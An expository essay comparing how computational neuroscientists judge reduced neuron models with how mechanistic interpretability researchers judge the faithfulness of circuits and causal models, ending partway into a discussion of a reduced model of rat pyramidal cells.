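# Judging simplified models: neuron model reduction in neuroscience and faithfulness in mechanistic interpretability

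## Neuron models, neural networks and their simplified versions

Model reduction means replacing a large model with a smaller one that still serves some purpose. It is routine in computational neuroscience and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Computational neuroscientists simulate a nerve cell as hundreds or thousands of connected pieces, then look for a model with a handful of pieces, or just one, that responds in much the same way. Interpretability researchers look for a small set of a network's parts, or a short algorithm, that accounts for one of its behaviours. Researchers in both fields then have to show that the small model (the reduced model) is faithful to the large one (the detailed model).

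Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers simplify models for somewhat different reasons. Herz, Gollisch and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations*, gave two reasons for reducing neuron models. A detailed model has too many variables for anyone to understand mathematically, and it runs too slowly for simulations of large networks of cells. Interpretability researchers care mainly about understanding. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers already know the low-level facts about a neural network but lack an algorithm that people can follow and that simplifies those facts without misrepresenting them.

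A neuroscientist can read or set any voltage in a detailed neuron model, and an interpretability researcher can do the same with any number in a neural network. But the detailed neuron model is already a simplification of a living cell, whereas the network is what interpretability researchers want to explain. A reduced neuron model can therefore agree with the detailed model and still misrepresent the cell.

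### What a neuron model contains

A typical neuron has a cell body, or soma, with two kinds of fibre growing out of it. Dendrites branch like a tree and receive most of the input. The axon carries the output to other cells. The contact between two neurons is called a synapse. The cell that sends the signal is usually called the presynaptic cell, and the one that receives it the postsynaptic cell (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, *Neuronal Dynamics*).

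A voltage difference exists across the cell's membrane. Ion channels are small holes in that membrane through which charged particles flow, and voltage or chemicals can open and shut many of them, as NeuroWiki's *Course Topics* explains. At a synapse, a chemical from the presynaptic cell opens channels in the postsynaptic one. Voltage-controlled channels produce the spike, the brief pulse by which neurons signal over distance. Once the voltage has risen far enough, sodium channels open, the sodium flowing in raises the voltage further, and still more channels open. Within a millisecond or so the sodium channels shut and potassium channels bring the voltage back down. In pyramidal cells, a common type in the cortex, spikes start in the first stretch of the axon, about 20 to 40 micrometres from the soma, according to Brette (2015), in *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of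 Spike Initiation?*

A synapse's effect on the soma depends on its position. Charge leaks out along a dendrite, so an input at a far tip reaches the soma smaller and later than one close by. Many dendrites also have voltage-gated channels that can start local spikes. In *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics*, Makarov, Chavlis and Poirazi (2025) placed 40 synapses on a simulated pyramidal cell. The synapses barely made the cell fire when they were scattered over the dendritic tree, but drove it strongly when they were packed into five branches. A reduced model that merges branches can lose this difference.

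To calculate such effects, modellers cut the cell into compartments, each small enough that one voltage describes the whole piece. The currents into and out of a compartment have to balance. *A model-based prediction of the calcium responses in the striatal synaptic spines* gives the balance for an unbranched row of compartments. With all neighbours gathered into one sum, so that it also covers branch points, and with injected current counted as positive when it enters the cell, the equation for compartment *j* is

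$$C_j\frac{dV_j}{dt} = -g_{\text{leak},j}(V_j-E_{\text{leak}}) - I_{\text{chan},j} - I_{\text{syn},j} + I_{\text{stim},j} + \sum_k g_{jk}(V_k-V_j)$$

The left side is the current that charges the membrane, which equals the membrane's capacitance times the rate of change of its voltage. The leak term is the current through channels that are always open, and it pulls the voltage towards a resting value. $I_{\text{stim}}$ is the current an experimenter injects.

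$I_{\text{chan}}$ is the sum of the currents through the voltage-controlled channels. Each type of channel contributes its maximum conductance, times the fraction of channels open, times the difference between the voltage and the voltage at which that ion's net flow stops. For the classical sodium channel this is $\bar g_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{\text{Na}})$. The gating variables $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1. Each follows an equation of the form $dm/dt = (m_\infty(V)-m)/\tau_m(V)$, so it moves towards a target at a speed, and both depend on the voltage. The synaptic current has a similar form, except that incoming spikes control its conductance. In *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations*, for example, the conductance jumps at each incoming spike and then decays with a time constant of 1 millisecond.

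The last term couples the equations, because each compartment's voltage appears in its neighbours' equations. The coupling conductance $g_{jk}$ depends on the dendrite's shape. Between two identical cylinders of diameter $d$ and length $l$, it is proportional to $d^2/l$, so halving the diameter cuts it to a quarter.

The striatal model has 156 compartments. Herz and colleagues put the number for complex dendritic trees at more than 1,000. If each of 1,000 compartments had only the classical sodium and potassium channels, it would need one equation for voltage and three for the channels' gating variables, so the model would have 4,000 coupled equations.

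### From a thousand compartments to one

Herz and colleagues sort single-neuron models into five levels of detail. The table follows their order, with integrate-and-fire models in a separate row and the two most abstract levels combined in one.

| Model | What it contains | What it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed multicompartment | The branching tree, with channels and synapses at their places | Voltages and ionic currents all over the cell |
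| Reduced compartmental | The soma and one or a few dendritic compartments | Voltages and currents at the soma and in a lumped dendrite |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley | One voltage, with sodium and potassium channels | Spike times, spike shape and ionic currents at one place |
| Integrate-and-fire | One voltage and a spike threshold | Spike times and the voltage between spikes |
| Cascade and black-box | Filters, or probabilities of a response given a stimulus | Firing rates or response statistics |

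*Physics-constrained inference of somatic dynamics from dendritic recordings with sparse somatic supervision* (2026) uses a two-compartment model of a pyramidal cell in the amygdala. Two compartments are the fewest that can still represent a neuron's spatial structure. The model has one balance equation for the soma, one for the main dendrite, and a single coupling conductance between them. The Hodgkin-Huxley model drops the coupling term but keeps the voltage-controlled channels. Its classical version has four equations, one for the voltage and three for gating variables. The integrate-and-fire model drops the voltage-controlled channels too. Its membrane charges and leaks, and when the voltage reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage.

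A more detailed model in the table is not necessarily more realistic. Brette makes this argument with two toy planes: a wooden one with a propeller and a cockpit, which cannot fly, and a folded paper one, which can. A Hodgkin-Huxley model makes more kinds of prediction than an integrate-and-fire model does, but for cortical cells several of the extra predictions are wrong. For example, its sodium channels open gradually as the voltage rises, taking about 12 mV to go from 27 to 73 per cent open, so its spikes should begin gently. Spikes recorded at the soma instead begin with a sharp kink, probably because the spike starts in the axon, which a single-compartment model leaves out. The variable called "sodium gate" may therefore correspond poorly to anything measurable at the soma. Integrate-and-fire models with a slow adaptation process also predict spike times better than the Hodgkin-Huxley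 model does.

The amount of detail a neuron model needs depends on the cell and the question. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) treats most retinal cells as single compartments and holds that this accounts for most phenomena of interest, even the detection of motion direction, despite evidence of dendritic spikes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that only experiments can settle how complex models of whole brains need to be.

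### What a neural network contains

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are called activations. Activations change with the input while the weights stay fixed, much as a cell's voltages change while its channel densities stay the same.

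Language models work on text cut into short pieces, and each piece has its own list of activations at every layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head calculates how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds the weighted mix of their contents to that position. Each layer has many heads, which can do different things. For example, one may copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and another may mark that a name has occurred twice.

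The variables a neural network computes with, called features, seldom correspond to single units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. A feature is often a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations. Researchers commonly look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can differ in their individual features but match in the broader subspaces those features span. Interpretability researchers therefore have to justify their choice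 of parts as well as the relations between them, whereas a compartment in a neuron model has an anatomical location before any analysis begins.

Finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues describe language models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to the task they were trained on. They see the same gap in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many visual areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise objects. To find out what a network uses, researchers can intervene by setting an activation to a chosen value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The value may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the same component produced for a different input (an interchange intervention). Neuroscientists do the equivalent when they inject current, hold a voltage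 fixed or block a channel. In a simulated cell, Makarov and colleagues cut the conductance of one channel type, which opens when the voltage falls, by 80 per cent. The slow partial recovery of voltage that normally follows a negative current step disappeared, so in that model the recovery depends on those channels.

### Circuits and causal models

Reduced models of networks come in two main forms. One is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly produces one behaviour. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 963 connections in the published version of that circuit, and only 24 in a circuit that fills in the documentation of Python functions. Researchers usually run a circuit inside the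 full network and overwrite the signals on all the connections it leaves out, so running it this way saves no computing time, unlike running a reduced neuron model.

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on others. It doesn't have to contain any part of the network. In another behaviour that Geng and colleagues use, the network is given a text in which something began in a certain year and has to supply a later year for its end. A causal model of this could have one variable for the last two digits of the first year, a second for the set of larger two-digit numbers, and a third for the answer, chosen from that set. To connect the causal model to the network, a researcher needs a mapping that specifies which activations stand for which variable. Causal abstraction is the theory of when interventions matched by this mapping give matching results in the causal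 model and the network.

### Right outputs for the wrong reasons

Herz and colleagues describe a neuron in the locust that tracks approaching objects by multiplying an object's apparent size $x$ by its angular velocity $y$. The shape of its output curve suggests that the dendrite adds the two logarithms and that the cell's output stage then takes the exponential:

$$\exp(\log x+\log y)=xy$$

Now suppose someone proposes a reduced model that calculates $\frac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$. This also equals $xy$ for every $x$ and $y$, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two models. With $x=2$ and $y=3$, both give 6. But adding 1 to $\log x+\log y$ in the logarithmic model changes its output to about 16.3, while adding 1 to $x+y$ in the reduced model changes its output to 8.75. If the cell does work with logarithms, the reduced model reproduces its outputs exactly but gets its mechanism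 wrong.

In practice, a reduced model usually matches only approximately and over a limited range of inputs, but the difficulty is the same in both fields. Makarov and colleagues note that very different combinations of channel properties can give a neuron model nearly identical responses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that matching a network's outputs is not enough to explain it if the algorithm behind them differs, and Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories with no connection to a network's internal workings.

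In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) built a system that proposes models of unknown processes, including a simulated Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, and chooses experiments to decide between the models. Murphy starts from the premise that passive observation typically leaves a model's hidden parts undetermined, and that interventions can distinguish explanations that observation cannot. But different hidden mechanisms can also respond alike to interventions, so Murphy scores the system on how well it predicts new experiments rather than on whether it recovers the true mechanism.

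### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" to mean both a score given to circuits and a relation between an explanation and a network's internal process.

The score measures how much of the network's performance a circuit reproduces by itself. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it, in essence, as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

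where $m$ is average performance on the task and "nothing" is the network with every component overwritten. Performance is often the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. If that preference is 4.0 in the full network, 0.5 with everything overwritten and 3.3 for the circuit, the score is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out parts that normally work against the right answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore uses two summary measures, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises distance from the full network in either direction. Other work reverses the scale. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), "faithfulness" is a distance between the output probabilities of circuit and network, so that zero is perfect.

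A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task when particular signals replace those from the rest of the network. It does not show how much the intact network relies on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is removed, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. A better score also does not always mean a better circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automatic search methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, a faithfulness score based on output probabilities was better for the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well on new prompts. They attribute this partly to the replacement signals, which give the remaining parts inputs they would not get in the intact network. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the incorrect ranking reversed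 in 96.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second meaning explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, over some distribution of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* and stress that such faithfulness is a matter of degree and depends on the chosen inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks claims on a six-level scale. Its top level, "mechanistic faithfulness", is even stricter, because it requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. Preserving behaviour when a reconstruction replaces the original activations is only the fourth level.

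Neuroscientists have no comparable technical term. When Makarov and colleagues write that a simplified neuron model "faithfully" reproduces observations, they mean that it agrees with measured responses.

From here on, "faithfulness" without a qualifier means agreement with how the detailed model produces its behaviour, for both neurons and networks. The "circuit faithfulness score" is the share of the full network's task performance that a circuit reproduces by itself. "Behavioural equivalence" means agreement in outputs only, over a stated set of inputs.

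## Stating what the simplified model is for and what it claims

Whether a reduced model is good enough depends on what people want it for. The usual purposes are faster simulation, prediction and explanation, and each requires different evidence.

### Speed, prediction and explanation

Someone simulating a large network of cells wants a simplified neuron model that runs faster than the detailed one. To justify using it, they need to show that it gives the same outputs as the detailed model for the inputs it will receive during the simulation, and that the measured speedup is large enough to be useful. The simplified model's internal workings matter only if the simulation also records an internal quantity, such as the voltage in a dendrite.

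A model meant for prediction has to be right about cases that nobody used to build it. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, therefore ask for tests on new inputs, since a model that only describes the existing data would pass a test on the old ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only on outside grounds such as the oracle's record. But even a long record of success under certain conditions gives little reason to trust the model after a drug has blocked one of the cell's channels, or after someone has trained the network further.

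An explanation has to identify the right causes. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, describes an account of causation in which a factor explains a phenomenon if changing the factor would change the phenomenon, so the natural evidence is a set of interventions. Cao and Yamins add that people must be able to reason with the model. Being small is not enough to make a model usable in this way, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it.

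A model can do well at one of these purposes and badly at another. Cao and Yamins discuss a seven-layer artificial network trained to imitate a multicompartment model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the cortex. The network reproduces the multicompartment model's responses well, even on data outside its training set. But its seven layers do not correspond to seven parts of the cell arranged in series, and its weights have no physical meaning. Any description that fit both models would be too coarse to run. The textbook account of how a synapse works, by contrast, names real parts and what they do, but most of its predictions are only qualitative.

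In interpretability, too, the standard depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that someone who wants to monitor or steer a network may manage with a rougher explanation than someone who has to guarantee how a safety-critical system will behave. They conclude that people can interpret a network only to a chosen precision, and by a chosen measure of precision. It is therefore incomplete to claim that "the circuit explains the behaviour". Readers can check a claim such as "the circuit reproduces 90 per cent of the network's preference for the right name", though it concerns only performance.

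### Five claims of increasing strength

Hu and colleagues draw distinctions that researchers on both brains and networks have tended to blur. These distinctions yield five explanatory claims of roughly increasing strength. The examples in the table are invented, and they involve a neuron whose dendrite has calcium channels and a network that completes a text with a year later than the one it was given. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations.

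| Claim | Neuron example | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The dendrite's voltage differs according to which branch received the input | A probe can read the first year's last two digits from an attention head's output |
| The system uses the information | Removing that voltage difference removes a difference in firing | Erasing the digits from the output makes the network offer earlier years |
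| A component matters causally | Blocking the calcium channels lowers the firing rate | Overwriting the head's output with an average makes the answers worse |
| The component has a stated role | The channels amplify inputs only when several arrive together | The head carries the digits to the position where the answer goes |
| The roles have a stated organization | The dendrite amplifies its inputs first, and the soma then adds the results | One group of heads carries the digits, and later components use them to favour larger numbers |

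The order is only rough. Researchers can show that a component matters before anyone knows what information it carries.

Besides giving examples from human vision and language models, Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a network relies on the property the probe decodes. Neuroscientists narrow the gap between the information present and the information used by counting only what a weighted sum of the recorded activity can recover. The rationale, which Cao and Yamins give but not everyone accepts, is that downstream neurons can do little more than compute such a sum, so they can't extract information that requires more complex processing. But even information that downstream neurons can extract may go unused.

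Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Harding, require more before saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. Suppose the network receives a text about a war that began in 1732 and gives an end year above 32. A researcher then replaces the activations that supposedly hold the digits with those from a text about a war that began in 1780. If they do hold the digits, the network should now tend to give numbers above 80. This test is stricter than erasing the digits, because almost any damage can make the answers worse, but few changes will move them to a particular wrong value.

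An experiment can show that a component matters without showing what it does. The effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the system reacts, as experiments with brain lesions in songbirds and the removal of attention heads have shown. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the operation that a component supposedly performs and to predict from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay nearly the same.

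Knowing the roles does not show how they fit together either. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that have to wait before moving. During the wait, neurons in a motor area of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, both might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, these results suggest that either hemisphere can sustain the activity, and that an undisturbed side can restore the other through the link between them. A reduced model with a single "preparation" variable might fit the normal activity well, but it could not represent the difference between silencing one side and silencing both.

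Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent over training and across model sizes, although different components came to carry it out. A claim about the algorithm may therefore hold for the whole family of networks, even if a list of the attention heads involved holds for only one network at one point in training. Researchers should say whether their claim is about the algorithm or the components, and how they made their measurements, since the apparent importance of a component can change with the replacement signals and the performance score.

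### Which system the model has to match

A detailed neuron model is itself fitted to data. Experimenters typically record voltage at the soma and perhaps at one or two places on a dendrite. Modellers then choose channel densities for hundreds of compartments so that the model reproduces those recordings. Cao and Yamins report that the multicompartment model of the layer 5 pyramidal cell is accurate enough, "at least in isolated circumstances", for researchers to use it as the ground truth for other models. Researchers used it this way when they trained the seven-layer network.

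A reduced model's error about the cell therefore depends on the detailed model's error too. Let $C$, $D$ and $R$ be the firing rates of the cell, the detailed model and the reduced model for the same input. Then

$$\bigl|\,|D-C|-|R-D|\,\bigr| \;\le\; |R-C| \;\le\; |D-C|+|R-D|$$

Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second and the detailed model fires 25 times. A reduced model that stays within 1 spike per second of the detailed model is still wrong about the cell by 4 to 6 spikes per second, and even a perfect reduction would be wrong by 5. A reduced model that fires 21 times a second would match the detailed model poorly but be nearly right about the cell. Anyone who claims to have a good model of the cell has to test it on recordings from cells, as the organisers of a well-known spike-prediction competition did, and preferably on recordings not used to fit the detailed model.

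"The cell" also needs specifying, because animals differ. Cao and Yamins propose judging a model of a brain area by how well one animal's activity predicts another's. The best networks they discuss predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, with a correlation of about 0.7. They cite unpublished work in which the correlation between animals is about 0.8. By that standard the networks fall short by about 0.1, instead of the 0.3 that separates them from a perfect correlation. The standard suits a claim about the species but is too lenient for a reduced model of one particular cell, because variation between animals can't account for that model's errors.

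In interpretability, the network is usually the target itself, so the error $|D-C|$ disappears. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that exact readings and perfectly repeatable experiments are unusual, and compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who could see and move every atom. A mismatch between a circuit and the network therefore can't be due to recording errors.

The advantage applies only to claims about the network itself. Many products add software that samples a language model's outputs, gives it tools or combines it with other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the network may not explain what the whole system does. The problem is greater when scientists train a network on data from a field such as biology and study its internals to learn about that field. Hu and colleagues treat any mechanism found this way as a source of hypotheses, since the network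 may have learned a different computation from the one that produced its data. The network then has the same role as the detailed neuron model, and a circuit can be faithful to it but wrong about the process that produced the data.

### How much detail an explanation can leave out

Reduced models omit details by design, and philosophers of neuroscience disagree about how much this limits what the models can explain. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind it. In Ross's account of their position, the variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties or organization, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between components. On this view,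 a model that fails this test may still describe or predict the phenomenon.

The test is easier to pass than it sounds, because Kaplan has written elsewhere that a single corresponding variable can be enough. Kaplan and Craver also hold that, among models that pass, adding more of the relevant mechanistic detail improves the explanation. This claim is a bigger problem for anyone who simplifies. Taken at face value, it would make a two-compartment model a worse explanation than the thousand-compartment model it came from, if the lost detail was relevant.

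The Hodgkin-Huxley model shows why a reduced model offered as an explanation has to come with its mapping. Craver denied that it was a full mechanistic explanation, because its terms for the "activation" and "inactivation" of channels were placeholders for parts that nobody had identified. *Potential Controversies* (2017) disputes both this reading and the suggestion that Hodgkin and Huxley shared it. Cao and Yamins think the parties agree on the main point, that the model is mechanistic once its gating variables correspond to subunits of the ion channels. The equations stayed the same, but researchers could now say what the variables stood for.

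Ross gives the best reply to Kaplan and Craver, and it comes from reduced neuron models. In 1960 Richard FitzHugh cut down the Hodgkin-Huxley model by grouping its variables according to their speed and effect. The voltage and the opening of sodium channels change fast, while the closing of sodium channels and the opening of potassium channels are slower. Two variables can stand for the two groups:

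$$\frac{dV}{dt}=f(V,w),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=g(V,w)$$

Here $V$ stands for whatever excites the cell and $w$ for whatever lets it recover. Every state of the model is a point on a plane, and a spike is a loop in that plane. The same diagram can describe neurons with quite different channels. A list of one cell's channels does not explain why these neurons behave alike, because the others behave the same way with different channels.

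Kaplan and Craver answer this with a later definition, quoted by Cao and Yamins, on which a complete mechanism contains all and only the factors relevant to a stated contrast. If the contrast is between cells that fire in sudden spikes and cells whose voltage rises smoothly, the exact channel types may be irrelevant, and a complete model can omit them. If it is between a healthy cell and one with a mutant potassium channel, $w$ is far too coarse. This definition seems to remove much of the disagreement, but it makes relevance depend on a question that the modeller has to state.

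Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, go further than Ross's example requires in denying that such models explain by sharing features with real systems. On their view, the explanation lies in an account of why a whole class of systems shows the same large-scale behaviour, namely that the details in which the systems differ don't affect it. Lange (2015) objects, in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, that this cannot account for the apparent one-way direction of such explanations, and that the proposal risks reducing to the common-features view it rejects. The second objection is strong, because showing that the differences don't matter apparently requires identifying something the systems share that does matter. McKenna (2021) replies, in *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, that Lange mistakes the purpose of these explanations by taking them to relate a model to particular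 target systems.

Whoever is right, a modeller who claims to have a minimal model has to vary the omitted details across the class and show that the behaviour persists. A close fit to one detailed model cannot show this.

Cao and Yamins side with Kaplan and Craver on the need for a mapping but allow much more abstraction. They look for the least detailed description that still runs, meaning that it takes the same kind of input as the real system and produces the behaviour in question on new cases. A diagram of brain areas joined by arrows fails, because nobody can feed it an image and get a category out. They also require the mapping from model to brain to be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal's brain to another's. For the later visual areas they provisionally take this to be a linear map, in which fixed weights $a_{ji}$ turn the responses of model units into the response of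 neuron $i$ to any image $x$:

$$n_i^{\text{animal}}(x)\approx\sum_j a_{ji}\,n_j^{\text{model}}(x)$$

A network with one enormous layer can approximate the input-output function of a deep network, but it would fail this requirement because no linear map could match its single layer to a series of brain areas. Deep networks trained to categorise images do better, because their late layers best predict inferior temporal cortex and their intermediate layers best predict the area that sends it input.

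Cao and Yamins concede that a linear map may be too loose. For instance, a weighted mix of edge-detecting cells may not itself detect edges. A more serious objection, which follows from the ladder of claims, is that a good linear fit shows only that a layer and a brain area carry similar information. A claim about mechanism also requires evidence that disturbing the layer has the same consequences as disturbing the area.

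Interpretability researchers now have the same dispute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for the one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels is real. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in a larger mechanism or as a mechanism in its own right, made up of ion channels. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Hu and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat the choice of part as a hypothesis. Neither the single unit nor the population is the right level everywhere. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective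 neurons, but in an artificial network, manipulating single interpretable units changed its behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that purpose and prior theory shape every explanation. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for example, already assume that features are sparse and linear. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network has a unique idealised explanation in its own internal computations, which a faithful account approximates. If two research groups propose different reduced models of one behaviour, Williams and colleagues hold that the models can both be good, provided each supports interventions at its own level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would judge both against the same sequence of internal steps, so if the models disagree about those steps, at least one is wrong.

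Ayonrinde and Jaburi further assume that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They call this a conjecture, and hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Cao and Yamins doubt the equivalent for brains, and think a concise description between the mechanism and the behaviour may not exist. If the same is true of some network behaviours, no reduced model of them will be both faithful and short enough for a person to follow. A researcher who keeps finding only large, untidy circuits may then have nothing simpler to find.

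## Choosing the inputs the simplified model must cover

A reduced model can match the detailed model on some inputs and fail on others, so anyone claiming that the two behave equivalently has to state which inputs the claim covers. The choice of inputs also affects how small the reduced model can be. If the inputs are all alike, many of a neuron's channels or a network's components may make no difference to the output, and the modeller can leave them out.

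Two groups of neuroscientists chose very different inputs when simplifying layer 5 pyramidal cells in the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. One group studied a single kind of stimulus and got a short formula. The other used a wide range of random inputs and needed an artificial neural network with seven layers.

### Simulating a whisker touch

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) investigated which properties of a cell's synaptic input determine whether the cell spikes. They studied cells that carry signals out of the barrel cortex, where each whisker has its own column of cells. Their stimulus was a passive deflection of one whisker in an anaesthetised rat. The cells respond to it quickly, and many respond to several whiskers.

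It is hard to record when and where every synapse on a living cell is active while also recording the cell's spikes, so the study used simulations. Its seven multicompartment models were based on the reconstructed shapes of five cells. An automatic search set the channel densities so that each model reproduced the cell type's known responses to injected current, including calcium spikes in the dendrites.

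Bast and colleagues then placed each model at 81 positions in and around one whisker's column, within a larger model of the barrel cortex and the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. The position determined which cells sent input to the neuron and where on its dendrites their synapses lay. They used recordings from rats to set how active those cells were after a touch. At each position, they simulated 1,000 touches to each of nine whiskers, the column's own and its eight neighbours. This gave 729,000 trials for each neuron model, all with the same kind of stimulus.

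### From thousands of synapses to one formula

Bast and colleagues grouped the active synapses by time, in steps of 1 millisecond, and by distance from the soma along the dendrite, in steps of 50 micrometres. They also separated excitatory synapses, which push the cell towards a spike, from inhibitory ones, which hold it back. Each group's weight is the product of a time weight and a distance weight, and the weighted count of active synapses is the net input at time $t$:

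$$\text{WNI}(t)=\sum_{s\in\{E,I\}}\;\sum_{\tau,\,z} n_s(z,\,t-\tau)\;w_s(\tau)\;u_s(z)$$

Here $n_s(z,t-\tau)$ is the number of synapses of type $s$ at distance $z$ that were active $\tau$ milliseconds before $t$. The sum covers the preceding 80 milliseconds and distances up to 1,300 micrometres. The time weights $w_s$ and distance weights $u_s$ are smooth curves, called filters. A search adjusted their shapes so that the net input best separated trials with a spike at a chosen millisecond from trials without one.

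The influence of an excitatory synapse next to the soma peaks, with a weight of 1, about 4 milliseconds after the synapse is active. The influence of inhibitory synapses peaks after about 9 milliseconds. The distance weights fall gradually to nearly zero at 500 micrometres, so the far dendrites contribute almost nothing. Because the formula multiplies the time and distance weights, it gives a synapse's influence the same time course at every distance. In a real dendrite, distant inputs reach the soma later, but ignoring this delay did little harm for this stimulus.

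Most of the formula's early mistakes came just after a spike, when the cell is harder to excite. Bast and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty $P$ that depends on the time since the last spike, $t_{\text{last}}$:

$$p(\text{spike at }t)=f\bigl(\text{WNI}(t)-P(t-t_{\text{last}})\bigr)$$

The curve $f$ gives the probability of a spike at each level of net input, based on how often the detailed model spiked at that level. In each millisecond, the reduced model spikes at random with this probability. It takes about as much computing as an integrate-and-fire model.

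They then tested whether the formula could be simplified further. It got worse when every synapse within 500 micrometres had the same distance weight, or when every synapse active in the last 50 milliseconds had the same time weight. Adding the type of cell each input came from didn't improve it, so they left cell type out.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Bast and colleagues scored the formula mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of spikes a model detects against its false alarm rate as the threshold for predicting a spike varies. The AUROC is the probability that the reduced model gives a higher score to a random case in which the detailed model spiked than to a random case in which it did not. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

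For the neuron model used to develop the method, the AUROC was 0.949 without the spike-history penalty and 0.990 with it. The penalty therefore cut the proportion of wrongly ordered pairs from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

They also counted the trials in which the reduced and detailed models agreed on whether the cell fired at all in the 25 milliseconds after the touch. Agreement averaged 90.9 per cent across the seven neuron models, ranging from 85.0 per cent to 96.7 per cent for that first model. An accuracy of 97 per cent is therefore the method's best case, and the average error rate is almost three times as high.

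Even 90 per cent agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cell responds. If a cell fires after only one touch in ten, a model that never fires will agree with it in 90 per cent of trials. Bast and colleagues published the full counts of agreements and disagreements, so readers can calculate this baseline.

They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the trials and kept the other 30 per cent for testing. This split can show whether the formula merely memorised particular trials, but not how it would do with another stimulus, because all the trials came from simulations with the same stimulus.

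The recordings from living rats are a more independent check, though not a fully independent one, because Bast and colleagues had adjusted the strength of inhibition in the detailed models to match real responses to the column's own whisker. Across the nine whiskers, the average response probabilities of the reduced models had a correlation of 0.77 with those of real cells, compared with 0.76 for the detailed models. By this measure, the reduction apparently did not worsen the match, and most of the mismatch with real cells was probably already present in the detailed models.

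### Changing the cell and changing its input

The formula has no term for calcium spikes or NMDA receptor currents, both of which are prominent in these dendrites. NMDA receptors are synaptic channels that pass more current when the local voltage is already high, so neighbouring active synapses strengthen each other's effects.

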